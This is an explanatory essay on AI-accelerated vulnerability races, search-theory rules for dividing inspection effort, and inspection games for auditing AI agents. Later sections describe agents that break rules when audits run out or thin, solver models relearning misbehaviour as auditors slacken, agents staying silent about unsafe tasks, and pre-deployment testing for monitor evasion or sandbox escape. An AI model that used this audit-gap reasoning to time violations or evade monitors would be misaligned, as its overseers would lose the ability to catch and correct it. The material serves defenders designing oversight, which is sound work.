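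Rudra (2026) explains in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* that under the Linux rules, developers publicly post the fix for an AI-found bug but leave out how to exploit the bug. Only the maintainers, who look after the code, receive the steps that trigger it. A public fix also gets automatic tests and reviews that a private one would miss. Agents like Madhavapeddy's may still work out the attack from the fix.

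### Repair capacity as the limit

So far, *d* has not depended on how many flaws the company finds. But suppose its engineers can repair ten flaws a week and its new agents find 20. The backlog grows by ten a week, and a flaw found after ten weeks has to wait another ten weeks for repair, so faster search has made *d* longer.

Pesoli and colleagues argue that defenders are now limited mainly by the time people need to confirm reports, review repairs and release them. The problem is worst in open-source projects, where AI agents can increase the number of reports much faster than the number of maintainers grows. Madhavapeddy adds that writing a security fix that breaks nothing else takes more work than finding the flaw.

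Willison (2026) quotes a comment in which the maintainer of the file-copying program rclone describes such a flood of security reports. The project received about 20 reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026, roughly 240 times the earlier monthly rate. About three quarters contained something that needed attention. The wait for a flaw's official identification number had also grown from two or three days to three or four weeks, although the maintainer could release fixes without one.

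AI can also speed up repair. *SoK* dates the first agents that checked their own patches without human help to October 2025. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Torvalds thought the worst might be over. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reports that AI-written fixes had come to outnumber bug reports in one part of the kernel. Repair capacity had therefore begun to grow, at least in a large project with many contributors.

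Writing the fix is only part of the repair delay. Suppose ten of the 37 days go into writing it and the rest into testing, release and installation. If agents make both searches and the writing ten times faster, the criminal's chance rises from 55% to 76%, only slightly less than the 82% it would reach if repair were no faster. The company has to shorten the other steps too. Canonical, which distributes the Linux version Ubuntu, has moved to a two-week cycle for stable updates, according to Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026). Google can send small updates directly to Chrome users. The maintainers of a library such as cohttp have no such control, because other people decide when to install the new version.

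### The advantage of searching before release

The race looks very different if the defender can start early. Before a company releases a program, its agents can search the code while the criminal has no copy. If the company searches for a time *b* before release, and postpones the release until it has repaired whatever it finds, a flaw survives with probability e^(−*mb*). The criminal's overall chance becomes

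*P* = e^(−*mb*) × (1 − e^(−*ad*) × *m*/(*a* + *m*)).

The next table uses a three-month head start, the same rates as before, and a repair delay that stays at 37 days after release. In the last column, the company's agents cannot find 10% of flaws, which the criminal's agents will eventually find.

| Speed of both searches | No head start | Three months' head start | Head start, but blind to 10% of flaws |
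|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 55% | 43% | 48% |
| 10× | 82% | 7% | 16% |
| 100× | almost 100% | almost 0% | 10% |

If the company has a head start, faster search on both sides helps it a lot, because it can find and fix most flaws before the criminal starts looking. This is the strongest reason to expect defenders to gain the most from AI agents. The blind spot and hard flaws limit the benefit. If a flaw is a hundred times harder for both sides to find, a three-month head start at ten times the base search speed still leaves the criminal with a 49% chance of finding it first.

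Nobody can get this head start for software already in use. Attackers can search old code today, and its owners may need years to repair or replace it. Many open-source developers also work in public, so attackers can read a change as soon as it is posted. These developers get a head start only if they search the change before posting it. Since most bugs fuzzers find come from recent changes, searching at that point would probably catch many new flaws.

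A defender with enough staff and good tools can also reduce its backlog of flaws in old code. Pesoli and colleagues cite Mozilla's report that Mythos Preview identified 271 bugs for version 150 of Firefox, and that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources in April 2026. Mozilla had connected its AI agents to its existing systems for testing, removing duplicate reports and releasing fixes. A large backlog therefore need not overwhelm a defender, though these figures don't include how many of the same flaws attackers had already found.

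Defenders also depend on outsiders who search for flaws after the release. Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026), in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, model this search as a race in which each searcher's chance of being first depends on its effort relative to its rivals'. When bounty platforms demand deposits or working demonstrations to reduce junk reports, they burden honest researchers but not attackers, who never submit reports. In one of the paper's calculations, these requirements cut the number of expert researchers from about 26 to nine. If ten attackers each searched as hard as a researcher, their combined chance of being first would rise from 28% to 53%.

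In the full model, the remaining researchers search harder, which offsets part of the loss, and the company spends less time reading reports. Oyama and colleagues find that the rules benefit a company only when the burden of reading reports is large enough, and that this threshold is higher for companies with more to lose from an attack. A company that is short of reviewers can therefore weaken its defence by making reports harder to submit.

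Searching first also helps with oversight and containment. Before a company gives an agent real work, it can have other agents look for ways to evade the monitor or escape the test machine, and it can delay deployment until it has fixed the flaws they find. The company controls the timing and has the only copy of the system, while few software makers have that much control after a release. But each new version of the agent may find routes that the testers could not, so the company needs time to search again whenever it changes the model.

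## Dividing inspection effort among many places

A company that searches its software before release still has to decide where its agents spend their time. Suppose it has two hours of agent time and three parts of the payment service to inspect. The company believes the service has at most one flaw, with a 50% chance that the flaw is in the checkout page, 30% in the refund form and 10% in the export tool. An equal division gives each part 40 minutes. Search theory gives a better division, in which the agents don't inspect the export tool.

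### The allocation rule

In *The Optimum Distribution of Effort* (1953), Koopman asked how to divide limited effort between two related tasks. In the search version, the target is in one of two areas of sea and the observer can only travel a certain distance. In *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory* (1970), Engler extended the solution to any number of areas.

Let *p*ᵢ be the chance that the flaw is in place *i*, λᵢ the search rate there, and *x*ᵢ the hours spent there. If the search in each place is random, the chance of finding the flaw is the sum over all places of

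*p*ᵢ(1 − e^(−λᵢ*x*ᵢ)).

The company wants to make this sum as large as possible with a total of *B* hours. A little more time in place *i* raises the sum at a rate of *p*ᵢλᵢe^(−λᵢ*x*ᵢ), the marginal return, which falls as the search there continues. If the marginal return is higher in the refund form than in the checkout page, the company gains by moving a minute from the page to the form. The best plan therefore has the same marginal return, μ, in every place that the company inspects. Setting the formula equal to μ and solving for the hours gives

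*x*ᵢ = max(0, ln(*p*ᵢλᵢ/μ)/λᵢ).

A place gets no time if its initial return is below μ. The searcher finds μ by starting with a high value and lowering it until the hours add up to *B*. *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (Hong, 2023) explains this procedure and takes the general theorem from a 1975 book by Lawrence Stone.

Let the search rate be 1 an hour in all three parts. With two hours, μ is 0.142, which is above the export tool's initial return of 0.1. The best plans for different budgets are:

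| Total hours | Checkout page | Refund form | Export tool | Chance of finding the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.26 | 0.74 | 0 | 52% |
| 4 | 2.04 | 1.53 | 0.43 | 70% |

Dividing the two hours equally would give a 44% chance of finding the flaw, and spending them all on the checkout page would give 43%. The best plan spends no time on the export tool until the budget exceeds ln 5 + ln 3, or about 2.7 hours. Faster agents have the same effect as a larger budget. If they search ten times as fast, the best plan divides the two hours among the three parts in shares of 37%, 34% and 29%.

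The company doesn't have to know its full budget in advance. If it plans for one hour and then gets another, the best use of the second hour brings the totals to 1.26 and 0.74 hours, the same split it would have chosen if it had planned for two hours from the start. Engler notes that Koopman found this property in 1946.

The company should start later on places that are hard to search, but give them more time once it starts. Suppose two parts are equally likely to contain the flaw, with search rates of 1 and 0.25 an hour. The company should spend its first 1.4 hours on the easy part, then give the hard part 48 minutes of every further hour, because the return there falls more slowly. If the budget is above 3.7 hours, the hard part gets more than half of it.

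### When the first hour finds nothing

The rule requires returns that diminish from the start. In *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, de Guenin (1961) considered the exponential formula fairly realistic for many military searches but unsuitable for some others. Engler gives prospecting for minerals and oil as examples.

AI agents may be another exception, because an agent often has to understand a component before it can find anything in it. Suppose this takes an hour for each part of the payment service. If the company still spends 1.26 hours on the checkout page and 0.74 on the refund form, its chance of finding the flaw is 11%. If it spends both hours on the checkout page, its chance is 32%. GPT-6 Sol's late increase in discoveries on the Windows kernel suggests that such delays can matter in practice.

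The formula also assumes that the planner can divide time as finely as desired, which is a major assumption behind similar results for moving targets (INFORMS, 2017). When agents need time to get started, a company should compare a few plans with realistic blocks of time instead of relying on marginal returns.

### What a faster attacker changes

The rule so far treats all flaws as equally harmful. Suppose that a flaw in place *i* would cost the company *v*ᵢ if an attacker found it, and that an attacker working at *s* times base speed finds it with probability 1 − e^(−*s*αᵢ). The expected loss from that place without an inspection is

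*w*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ*v*ᵢ(1 − e^(−*s*αᵢ)).

If the company inspects and repairs before the attacker starts, it can use the same allocation rule with *w*ᵢ in place of *p*ᵢ.

Consider two places that differ only in how easily the attacker finds the flaw. The easy flaw has an α of 0.1 and the obscure one has an α of 0.01. The company searches both places at a rate of 1 an hour and has two hours:

| Attacker's speed | Chance of finding the easy flaw | Chance of finding the obscure flaw | Ratio of weights | Hours for each place |
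|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 9.5% | 1.0% | 9.6 | 2.00 and 0 |
| 10× | 63% | 9.5% | 6.6 | 1.95 and 0.05 |
| 100× | almost 100% | 63% | 1.6 | 1.23 and 0.77 |
| 1,000× | 100% | almost 100% | 1.0 | 1.00 and 1.00 |

At a hundred times base speed, the attacker is almost certain to find the easy flaw, so further speed increases the danger only from the obscure one. A company that kept the priorities it set for slow attackers would never inspect the place with the obscure flaw.

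A faster attacker can reverse the order of priorities. If the obscure flaw would cause five times as much damage as the easy one, the easy flaw still has almost twice the weight at base speed. The weights are equal when the attacker is about 18 times as fast, and at a hundred times base speed the obscure flaw has about three times the weight. Against a very fast attacker, the weights depend only on how likely each flaw is and how much damage it would do. The exception is a flaw the attacker's agents can never find, which has no weight at any speed.

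However, a flaw that is obscure to the attacker is probably obscure to the company too. Suppose the company's search rate for the obscure flaw is 0.1 an hour instead of 1. If the attacker works at base speed, the company should spend 4.6 hours on the easy flaw before it starts looking for the obscure one. This threshold falls to 4.2 hours at ten times the base speed and 2.8 hours at a hundred times. The company should therefore still shift effort towards obscure flaws as attackers get faster, but if it has only two hours, it should spend them all on the easy flaw at any of these speeds.

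### Breadth and depth

A security team with many programs to test can search a few deeply or all of them briefly. Nikolić and Jain (2024), in *Fuzzing at Scale*, studied how to divide fuzzing time when programs far outnumber processors. Their scheduler, Boian, switches between programs every tenth of a second. It usually picks the program in which the fuzzer has recently reached the most new code per unit of time, and sometimes picks one at random in case its estimates are out of date. This is close to the allocation rule, except that Boian estimates the marginal returns as it goes.

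Boian reached 29% more code in total than an equal division of time did on 1,000 programs from the Linux version Ubuntu, with an average of 15 minutes per program. It gave some programs two minutes and others almost two and a half hours. The gain was 10% on 345 programs from OSS-Fuzz, with an average of an hour each. Changing the scheduler could help as much as changing the fuzzer. An older fuzzer with Boian reached 23% more code on the Ubuntu programs than a newer one that divided its time equally, but the two were level on the OSS-Fuzz programs. Nikolić and Jain ran each comparison only once, relying on the large number of programs to even out chance differences.

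A scheduler can reach more code in total while neglecting some programs. A simpler scheduler that gave old results as much weight as recent ones reached 15% more code on the Ubuntu programs than equal division. But it concentrated on the programs that kept producing new code, and equal division did better on more of the individual programs. The difference between the number of programs on which each method did better was 47% of all programs. If a company needs every program to pass a basic check, it should guarantee each one some time before giving more to the programs that produce the most new code.

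Nikolić and Jain then used Boian to test almost 5,500 Ubuntu programs for three days with each of two fuzzers, on 30 processor cores. They found 4,908 bugs in 675 programs, and the number was still rising at the end. They counted every distinct crash trace as a bug, so several bugs may have the same cause. They didn't repeat the search with equal time for each program, so it is unclear how many of the bugs they found because of the scheduler.

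*The Industrial Age of Hacking*, by Nosco, Marrero and colleagues, describes an experiment comparing broad and deep searches by people. In November 2019, 12 volunteers from US Cyber Command formed two teams and searched for flaws in an old version of OpenWrt, an operating system for routers. For four days, one team studied two programs in depth, while the other could choose from about 1,000 and had instructions to give up quickly on difficult programs and leave notes for more experienced colleagues. The teams then swapped methods.

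The teams mainly produced harnesses, small pieces of software that let a fuzzer feed inputs to a program. They built 103 when they searched broadly and 20 when they searched deeply. Nosco and colleagues ran each harness three times for 24 hours. Depending on the team and the run, the broad searches found 23 to 49 bugs and the deep ones two to four. The broad searches therefore produced about five times as many harnesses and found about twice as many bugs per harness.

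The comparison favoured breadth, because 1,000 programs contain more bugs than two do, and the two chosen for deep study were harder than average. Nosco and colleagues accept this but reply that real teams face the same choice. The team leaders were also investigators in the study. There were only 12 volunteers, and the difference was significant by the study's own test only when the results of both teams were combined.

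Counting bugs also leaves out *v*ᵢ. The two programs in the deep search accept network connections by default, so a flaw in either could be worth far more to an attacker than one in a program that few people install. The broad searches found about 11 times as many bugs, so the deep search would have been better only if its average bug were more than 11 times as harmful. Nosco and colleagues didn't score each bug's severity, but the broad searches alone found bugs that let an attacker write outside the intended area of memory, which are often serious.

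A sensible compromise is to search broadly first and go deeper where the early results are promising. This requires agents that can recognise a promising result. In the test by Wiz Research and Irregular, agents given a broad target rarely followed good leads far enough.

### An attacker who sees the plan

An attacker who knows how a company divides its inspections can search where they are weakest. In an open-source project, public fixes and test results reveal much of that division. The company is then the leader in a Stackelberg game, meaning that it chooses first and the attacker responds, and its best division may change.

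Suppose the two parts with search rates of 1 and 0.25 an hour each have an expected loss of $100,000 before inspection. The company has three hours, and the attacker has time for only one part. The allocation rule gives the easy part 1.71 hours and the hard part 1.29. This reduces the expected losses to about $18,000 and $72,000, so an attacker who sees the plan chooses the hard part.

To protect itself, the company should make the remaining losses equal, which takes 0.6 hours on the easy part and 2.4 on the hard one. The expected loss from an attack on either part is then $55,000. If the attacker can't see the plan and chooses a part at random, this change raises the average loss from $45,000 to $55,000. If both parts were equally hard to search, the two plans would be the same, since equal marginal returns would also mean equal remaining losses.

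*VCAO* (Mishra, 2026) applies this kind of game to the Linux kernel. In its system, a language model directs other agents and conventional testing tools. The system starts by mapping routes from the places where outsiders can send input to what an attacker wants, such as full control of the computer. Each step on a route has an estimated chance of containing a flaw and an estimated chance that an attacker can get past it.

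An optimisation program then divides the analysis time among parts of the kernel. It assumes that an attacker will see the division and take the route with the highest payoff. Since the company doesn't know who will attack, the program includes three types of attacker: a well-resourced group, an opportunist and an insider. The agents run the chosen tools, VCAO updates its estimates from the results, and the program divides the remaining time again. Mishra reports that each calculation takes less than five seconds for 500 files, 50 routes and three types of attacker.

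Mishra tested VCAO on old versions of five parts of the kernel, which contained 847 flaws that became public between 2019 and 2025:

| Method | Hours to first confirmed flaw | Findings per unit of budget, weighted by severity | False reports among those reaching reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal time for each file | 14.2 | 0.31 | 43% |
| Frequently changed files first | 11.8 | 0.39 | 38% |
| Fuzzing only | 8.4 | 0.42 | 31% |
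| Code scanning only | 9.7 | 0.59 | 47% |
| Several agents without the game | 5.1 | 0.81 | 25% |
| VCAO | 3.2 | 1.13 | 15% |

VCAO scored 2.7 times as high as fuzzing alone, but much of this gap may come from using more kinds of tools. The comparison with several agents is fairer, and VCAO scored 1.4 times as high in that one. When Mishra replaced only the game with a rule like Boian's, which balances good past results against the need to explore, the score fell by 21%.

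This is weak evidence that VCAO can handle an attacker who watches, because the 847 flaws were accidental and no attacker responded to the plan. The game may have helped because it directed effort to code that outsiders could reach, which would be useful even against an attacker who saw nothing. Mishra calculated that VCAO reduced the attacker's payoff by 68%, compared with 49% for several agents without the game, but these figures come from a model of the attacker. The language model may also have read about some of the flaws during training. Mishra also describes searches of newer kernel versions, where this would be less of a problem, but the published scores come from the old flaws.

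### When the probabilities are wrong

All these plans depend on the values of *p*ᵢ, which are guesses. In the payment service, the two-hour plan has a 72% chance of finding a flaw in the checkout page, a 52% chance if the flaw is in the refund form, and no chance if it is in the export tool. Dividing the two hours equally gives a 49% chance wherever the flaw is.

The next table shows what happens if the company uses the plan for probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 when other values are correct:

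| Correct probabilities | Company's plan | Equal division | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 52% | 44% | 52% |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | 44% | 44% | 46% |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 | 23% | 44% | 52% |

A small error in the estimates does little harm, but a large one can make the plan much worse than having no estimates. The company can limit the damage by moving 12 minutes to the export tool. This lowers its chance of success by about one percentage point when its estimates are right and raises it from 23% to 30% when they are reversed.

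Hong proves that, under mild conditions, for any set of estimates there is another that would give a better true chance of success at every moment. The improved estimates put more weight on the place where the target is, so a planner can't use the proof to find them. The only plan that always has the best true chance puts all its effort in the right place from the start, which requires knowing where the target is.

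When two experts disagree about where the flaw is, the company can average their estimates and make one plan, or make a plan for each expert and average the plans. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* describes a case in which one expert gives the first of two places a 99% chance of containing the target, the other gives it 17%, and the first expert's opinion counts three times as much. Averaging the plans works better in this case because the target is where the more confident expert expected it.

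With a search rate of 1 an hour and six hours to spend, averaging the plans raises the chance of finding a flaw in the first location from 97% to 99%, but lowers the chance of finding one in the second from 90% to 77%. Averaging gives a very confident expert more influence, so it is a poor choice unless that confidence has proved justified in the past.

New evidence can correct bad estimates during a search. In Mishra's tests, stopping VCAO from updating its estimates lowered the score by 31%, more than removing the game did. In the classical model, as with the index rule, a search that finds nothing gives no reason to change the plan. VCAO gets more informative results, such as a crash or a warning from a code scanner. After it finds a flaw, it also searches similar code for the same mistake. Removing this step lowered the score by 10%.

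VCAO's starting estimates come partly from the severity scores of past flaws. Severity measures how much harm a flaw could do, so it belongs in *v*ᵢ, and it is weak evidence of whether another flaw exists. The number of recent changes is a more natural guide because many bugs come from new code, though in Mishra's test, starting with frequently changed files improved the score only from 0.31 to 0.39.

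Records of past flaws are also biased toward the places people have inspected most. If a company has inspected its checkout page ten times as often as its export tool, it will probably have found more flaws in the page even if both are equally flawed. Allocating agents by the raw counts would send them back to the page and make the imbalance worse. The company should divide the number of flaws found in each place by the effort that went into inspecting it, and allow for the diminishing returns of repeated searches.

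The same bias affects oversight. A company that reviews its agents' code changes every day but rarely reads their emails will find many bad code changes and almost no bad emails. It can't tell from these results whether the emails are safe. To find out, its reviewers have to read some emails, even though the allocation rule would assign no time to them based on current estimates.

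## Random audits of agents that adapt

The allocation rule is based on a fixed chance of a flaw in each place. If the agents adapt, that chance depends on how often the company looks there. A company that never reads its agents' emails can't tell whether they are safe, and may also be giving the agents a reason to misuse email.

### The inspection game

The mathematics of this problem comes from arms control. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, considered an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as seismic tremors under a ban on nuclear tests. In 1966 Michael Maschler added the case where a detected violation is worse for both sides than honest conduct. The survey by Avenhaus and colleagues covers inspection games from this early work to their use in other fields where inspection is mandatory.

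In the simplest version, an agent chooses once between acting honestly, for a payoff of zero, and breaking a rule. It gains *g* if the violation goes undetected and loses *b* if the company catches it. An inspection costs the company *c* and detects a violation with probability δ. Detecting a violation averts a loss of *L*. Neither side knows the other's choice in advance.

If the company inspects with probability *p*, it catches a violation with probability *p*δ. The agent's average payoff from a violation is then *g*(1 − *p*δ) − *bp*δ, or *g* − *p*δ(*g* + *b*). This equals the payoff from honesty when

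*p* = *g*/(δ(*g* + *b*)).

If the agent breaks the rule with probability *q*, an inspection averts a loss of *q*δ*L* on average. This equals the cost of the inspection when

*q* = *c*/(δ*L*).

These two probabilities form an equilibrium, meaning neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. No pair of fixed choices has this property. If the agent always broke the rule, the company would always inspect. The agent would then behave, the company would stop inspecting, and the agent would break the rule again.

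With *g* = 1, *b* = 4, δ = 0.5, *c* = 1 and *L* = 20, the company inspects 40% of actions and the agent violates the rule in 10%. The equilibrium requires δ to exceed *g*/(*g* + *b*), which is 20% here. If inspections detect a smaller share of violations than that, even inspecting every action won't deter the agent.

### Why a larger penalty may not help

The penalty *b* appears in the formula for inspections but not in the one for violations. If the company raises the penalty from 4 to 9, the inspection rate falls from 40% to 20% and the agent still breaks the rule 10% of the time. A heavier penalty would deter the agent if inspections stayed the same, but the company has less reason to inspect a deterred agent, so it cuts inspections until the agent is willing to take the risk again.

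The company doesn't even save money. Before the change, it spends 0.4 per action on inspections and loses 1.6 to violations it misses. Afterwards it spends 0.2 and loses 1.8, so the total is still 2.

Violations become rarer only if the company has more reason to inspect. Cutting the cost of an inspection by 90% lowers the violation rate from 10% to 1%. If inspections instead cost the same but never miss a violation, the rate falls from 10% to 5%.

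### Committing in advance

The paradox disappears if the company can commit to an inspection rate. Suppose it announces that it will inspect a random 41% of actions. A violation now has an average payoff of −0.025, so a rational agent never breaks the rule. The company's average loss per action falls from 2 to 0.41. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the ideal inspection scheme as one that induces legal behaviour, and here a rate one percentage point above equilibrium is enough to do that.

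A larger penalty now helps as well. With a penalty of 9, the company can commit to an audit rate of 21% instead of 41%. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) proves a general version of this for an authority that checks claims, such as applications for benefits. When the authority commits to its audit probabilities, a higher penalty or a cheaper audit never makes it worse off. If the penalty rises, the authority can audit proportionally less, which leaves everyone's incentives unchanged and costs less.

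The commitment is hard to keep because successful audits deter violations and so find nothing. After a year without a violation, a manager who wants to save money will see 41% of actions inspected for no visible result. Von Stengel (2014) says in *Recursive Inspection Games* that the inspector can use a "roulette wheel", a random device whose probability others can verify. A company could let an outsider run the draw and check that reviewers opened every selected session.

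The rate also needs a safety margin. If inspections detect 45% of violations instead of 50%, the rate needed for deterrence is 44%. At 41%, a rational agent would then break the rule every time, and the company's loss would jump from 0.41 to almost 17 per action. A rate of 50% would add only 0.09 to the loss per action and would still deter the agent if inspections detected more than 40% of violations. In an example from Das and colleagues, the authority's payoff similarly jumps from 0.25 to almost 1.9 as the audit probability passes 25%.

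### Quotas that run out

In Dresher's game, the inspected side can count the inspections. Suppose a company has one audit to use on Monday or Tuesday, and an audit never misses a violation. The agent gains 1 if it breaks the rule undetected and loses 1 if it is caught. If the company uses the audit on Monday, the agent can safely break the rule on Tuesday. The company's best plan is to audit on Monday with probability 1/3. A violation on Monday then earns the agent 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 on average. Waiting until Tuesday, and breaking the rule only if the audit has been used, also earns 1/3 on average.

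Commitment doesn't close this gap. Von Stengel proves that, with commitment, the agent follows the rule while inspections remain and breaks it once they have run out. The company would do better to toss a coin each morning to decide whether to audit. This also uses one audit on average, but it makes the agent's average payoff from a violation zero on both days, so a coin slightly biased towards auditing deters the agent on both. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could similarly set an overall frequency of inspections instead of a fixed number.

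If a company takes 1,000 actions a day and selects each one for audit independently with a 40% chance, it will have between about 370 and 430 audits to do on most days. It needs capacity for more than 400, because if reviewers stop there, the last actions go unprotected on days when more are selected.

The company usually doesn't know how many violations it has already missed. In von Stengel's model, if the penalty is proportional to the gain from each violation, the company doesn't need to know, because the best inspection probabilities depend only on how many periods and inspections are left.

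### More actions, same budget

At an audit rate of 40%, the company must make 400 audits a day for 1,000 actions and 4,000 for 10,000 actions. If it still makes only 400 when there are 10,000 actions, it inspects 4% of them and catches 2% of violations. A violation is then worth 0.9 to the agent on average, almost as much as with no audits. Audits can therefore stop deterring violations just because agents act faster, even if the agents are no more skilled and each audit is as good as before.

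The company still catches as many violations as before. If 1% of actions break the rule, 400 audits catch about two violations a day at either volume. A fixed audit budget can therefore still reveal that a model tends to break the rule, and the company can then correct this in every copy. But the budget no longer makes an individual violation unprofitable, and the number that go undetected rises from about eight a day to 98.

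The next table shows how many audits the company needs for 10,000 actions, if each of the original audits costs 1:

| Change | Audits needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Audits detect every violation | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Automated audits at a tenth of the cost, same detection | 4,000 | 400 |
| Automated audits at a tenth of the cost, 25% detection | 8,000 | 800 |
| Only 1,000 of the actions can break the rule | 400 | 400 |
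| A violation gains the agent a tenth as much | 490 | 490 |
| Penalty of 49 instead of 4 | 400 | 400 |

Better detection can at most halve the number of audits here, because audits already catch half of the violations in the actions they inspect. Cheap automated audits save more, even if they catch only half as many of the violations they inspect. Automated audits that detect less than 20% of violations can't deter the agent on their own, but they can still support human reviewers. If an automated check of every action detects 15% of violations and its errors are independent of the reviewers' errors, the reviewers need to inspect about 1,180 actions instead of 4,000.

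Limiting what agents can do saves as much as cheap audits do, and it doesn't depend on how well anyone detects violations. An agent that can't send money outside the company needs no audits for fraudulent payments. However, these limits also prevent agents from doing some useful work.

False alarms raise the required inspection rate. If an audit wrongly penalises honest actions with probability *f*, an honest agent loses *pfb* on average, and the required rate becomes *g*/(δ(*g* + *b*) − *fb*). With *f* = 15%, the company has to inspect 53% of actions. If *f* exceeds 37.5%, no rate is high enough, because honest agents lose almost as much as dishonest ones. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) likewise derives a limit above which enforcement discourages useful cooperation between organisations that train a shared model.

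### When everyone lies at once

Das and colleagues calculate the minimum audit budget for a large group of applicants. Each applicant belongs to a category and receives a larger payment for claiming a higher one. Suppose the two highest categories pay 2 and 3, and the penalty for falsely claiming the highest is 4.5. If all *n* applicants claim it and the authority can make *B* audits, each faces an audit with probability *B*/*n*. Someone from the second category gains 1 by lying and loses 4.5 × *B*/*n* on average, so lying is profitable on average if *B*/*n* is below 1/4.5, or about 22%. People in lower categories gain even more from the same lie.

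The authority therefore needs more than 222 audits for 1,000 applicants and more than 2,222 for 10,000. With fewer, a situation where everyone claims the highest category can persist under any audit plan. If only 18 of 1,000 applicants belong in that category, 100 audits are enough to check every claim to it when people are honest, but only a tenth of the claims when everyone claims it.

This may be a greater danger with AI agents than with people, because a thousand copies of one model could all change their behaviour after the same update, while that many human applicants would rarely change theirs on the same day.

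Das and colleagues also find that, under certain conditions on payments and penalties, an authority with no fixed budget gains nothing by adjusting its audit rates to the claims it receives. In their simulations, when most applicants belong to the highest category, the authority does better by letting the others falsely claim it than by paying for the audits that would stop them. They assume that an audit always reveals a false claim and leave imperfect audits as an open problem.

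### Training an agent together with its auditor

An AI auditor also needs a reason to keep looking. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, study a solver that answers questions and an auditor that decides whether to challenge the answers. Both are AI models that learn from rewards. In the equilibrium of their game, the solver behaves well with probability

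(*r*_catch − *r*_audit)/(*r*_catch + *r*_fp),

where the auditor earns *r*_catch for catching a bad answer, pays *r*_audit for each audit and pays *r*_fp for a false alarm. The solver's penalty is again absent. If a catch earns 10, an audit costs 1 and false alarms cost nothing extra, the solver behaves well 90% of the time. If the designers add a penalty of 2 for false alarms, this falls to 75%, because the auditor becomes more cautious and the solver can get away with more.

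Models in training don't settle at this equilibrium. When the solver improves, the auditor learns that audits are a waste of effort, so the solver can learn to misbehave again. Agarwal and colleagues therefore change the rewards during training. A controller tries eight sets of rewards and gradually favours those that have recently given the best results by the designers' standards.

They tested this with the small coding model Qwen2.5-Coder. The solver wrote a program or declined to answer, and the auditor could write a test it expected the program to fail. With changing rewards, the share of wrong programs fell from 62% to 29%. The share ended at about 60% with either of two fixed sets of rewards, and at 62% when the solver trained alone.

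On 400 tasks from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, the solver gave wrong answers to 57%, compared with 84% for one of the fixed sets. But it declined so often that it solved fewer tasks in total. By the designers' scoring, it did worse on this benchmark than the original model. These results support changing the rewards as training proceeds, though Agarwal and colleagues trained each version only once. The results don't show that audits deter deliberate violations, because a wrong program is usually an honest mistake.

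### When audits fail to teach honesty

The inspection game assumes that an agent finds its best strategy, but experiments from October 2026 show how training can miss it. In *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game*, Casheekar and Tangirala (2026) study a team of agents that shares a reward for completed tasks. Several agents witness each task, and any of them can stop an unsafe one by reporting it. An auditor checks agents at random and fines those that stayed silent.

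Suppose four agents witness a task worth 1 to the team, and audits lead to an average fine of 0.375 for each silent agent. If all four report, the team loses 1 but avoids 1.5 in fines, so reporting is the best policy. If only one reports, the team still loses 1 but avoids only 0.375. Training usually changes behaviour in small steps, and the first step away from silence lowers the reward.

If all agents share one probability *x* of staying silent and decide independently, the team's average reward is *x*⁴ − 1.5*x*. The reward is −0.5 when everyone is silent. As silence becomes less common, it falls to −0.81 at *x* = 0.72, then rises to zero when everyone reports. A team that starts above 72% silence therefore drifts towards complete silence. To prevent this, the total expected fines must exceed 4 instead of 1. In general, a team with *k* witnesses per task may need *k* times the fines that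 would make reporting the best policy.

Casheekar and Tangirala then trained teams of 64 agents that had already learned to stay silent. One or more small neural networks controlled each team. They counted a run as a success if fewer than 1% of unsafe tasks and at least 90% of legitimate ones went ahead. The basic budget was enough to make reporting the best policy in every game:

| How the agents learned and acted | Successes at the basic budget | Successes at eight times the budget |
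|---|---|---|
| All agents shared one network | 0 of 48 | 35 of 48 |
| Witnesses of the same task had different networks | 9 of 48 | 44 of 48 |
| One network and one random draw for the whole team | 48 of 48 | Not tested |

The single draw made all agents report or stay silent together, so none had to report first. This works only if the tasks the team faces at a given moment are all unsafe or all legitimate, as they were in these experiments.

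The choice of whom to audit mattered too. In 24 further games, auditing all agents at the same rate let 99.98% of unsafe tasks go ahead. A plan with the same budget lowered this to 57% by auditing a few agents heavily enough that they learned to report regardless of what the others did. Their reports stopped some of the tasks, so the others had less to gain from staying silent. In the earlier games, similarly concentrated plans never audited 40 to 51 of the 64 agents.

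Even this plan succeeded in only 22 of 192 runs. One obstacle was a lack of experience to learn from, since a typical batch of 512 training episodes had an 82% chance of containing no report of an unsafe task. The plan also requires the auditor to know who witnessed each task. When the auditor had the wrong witnesses for 10% of tasks, the share of unsafe tasks that went ahead rose from 51% to 66% in the main experiments. Nobody has yet tested these plans on deployed agents.

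### Whether AI agents respond to penalties

People don't follow the theory closely either. In *Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game*, Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2016) had volunteers play employers who could inspect and employees who could shirk. In the equilibrium of a single round, inspection and shirking each have a 75% probability. Employers inspected 70% of the time, but employees shirked only about 46%. The pairs played repeatedly, which allows some cooperation that a single round doesn't.

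In other versions, employers could pay to punish or reward employees after each round. Shirking fell to 29% when employers could do this only after an inspection, and to 15% when they could give rewards without inspecting. In theory, the option should change nothing, because a selfish employer would never use it.

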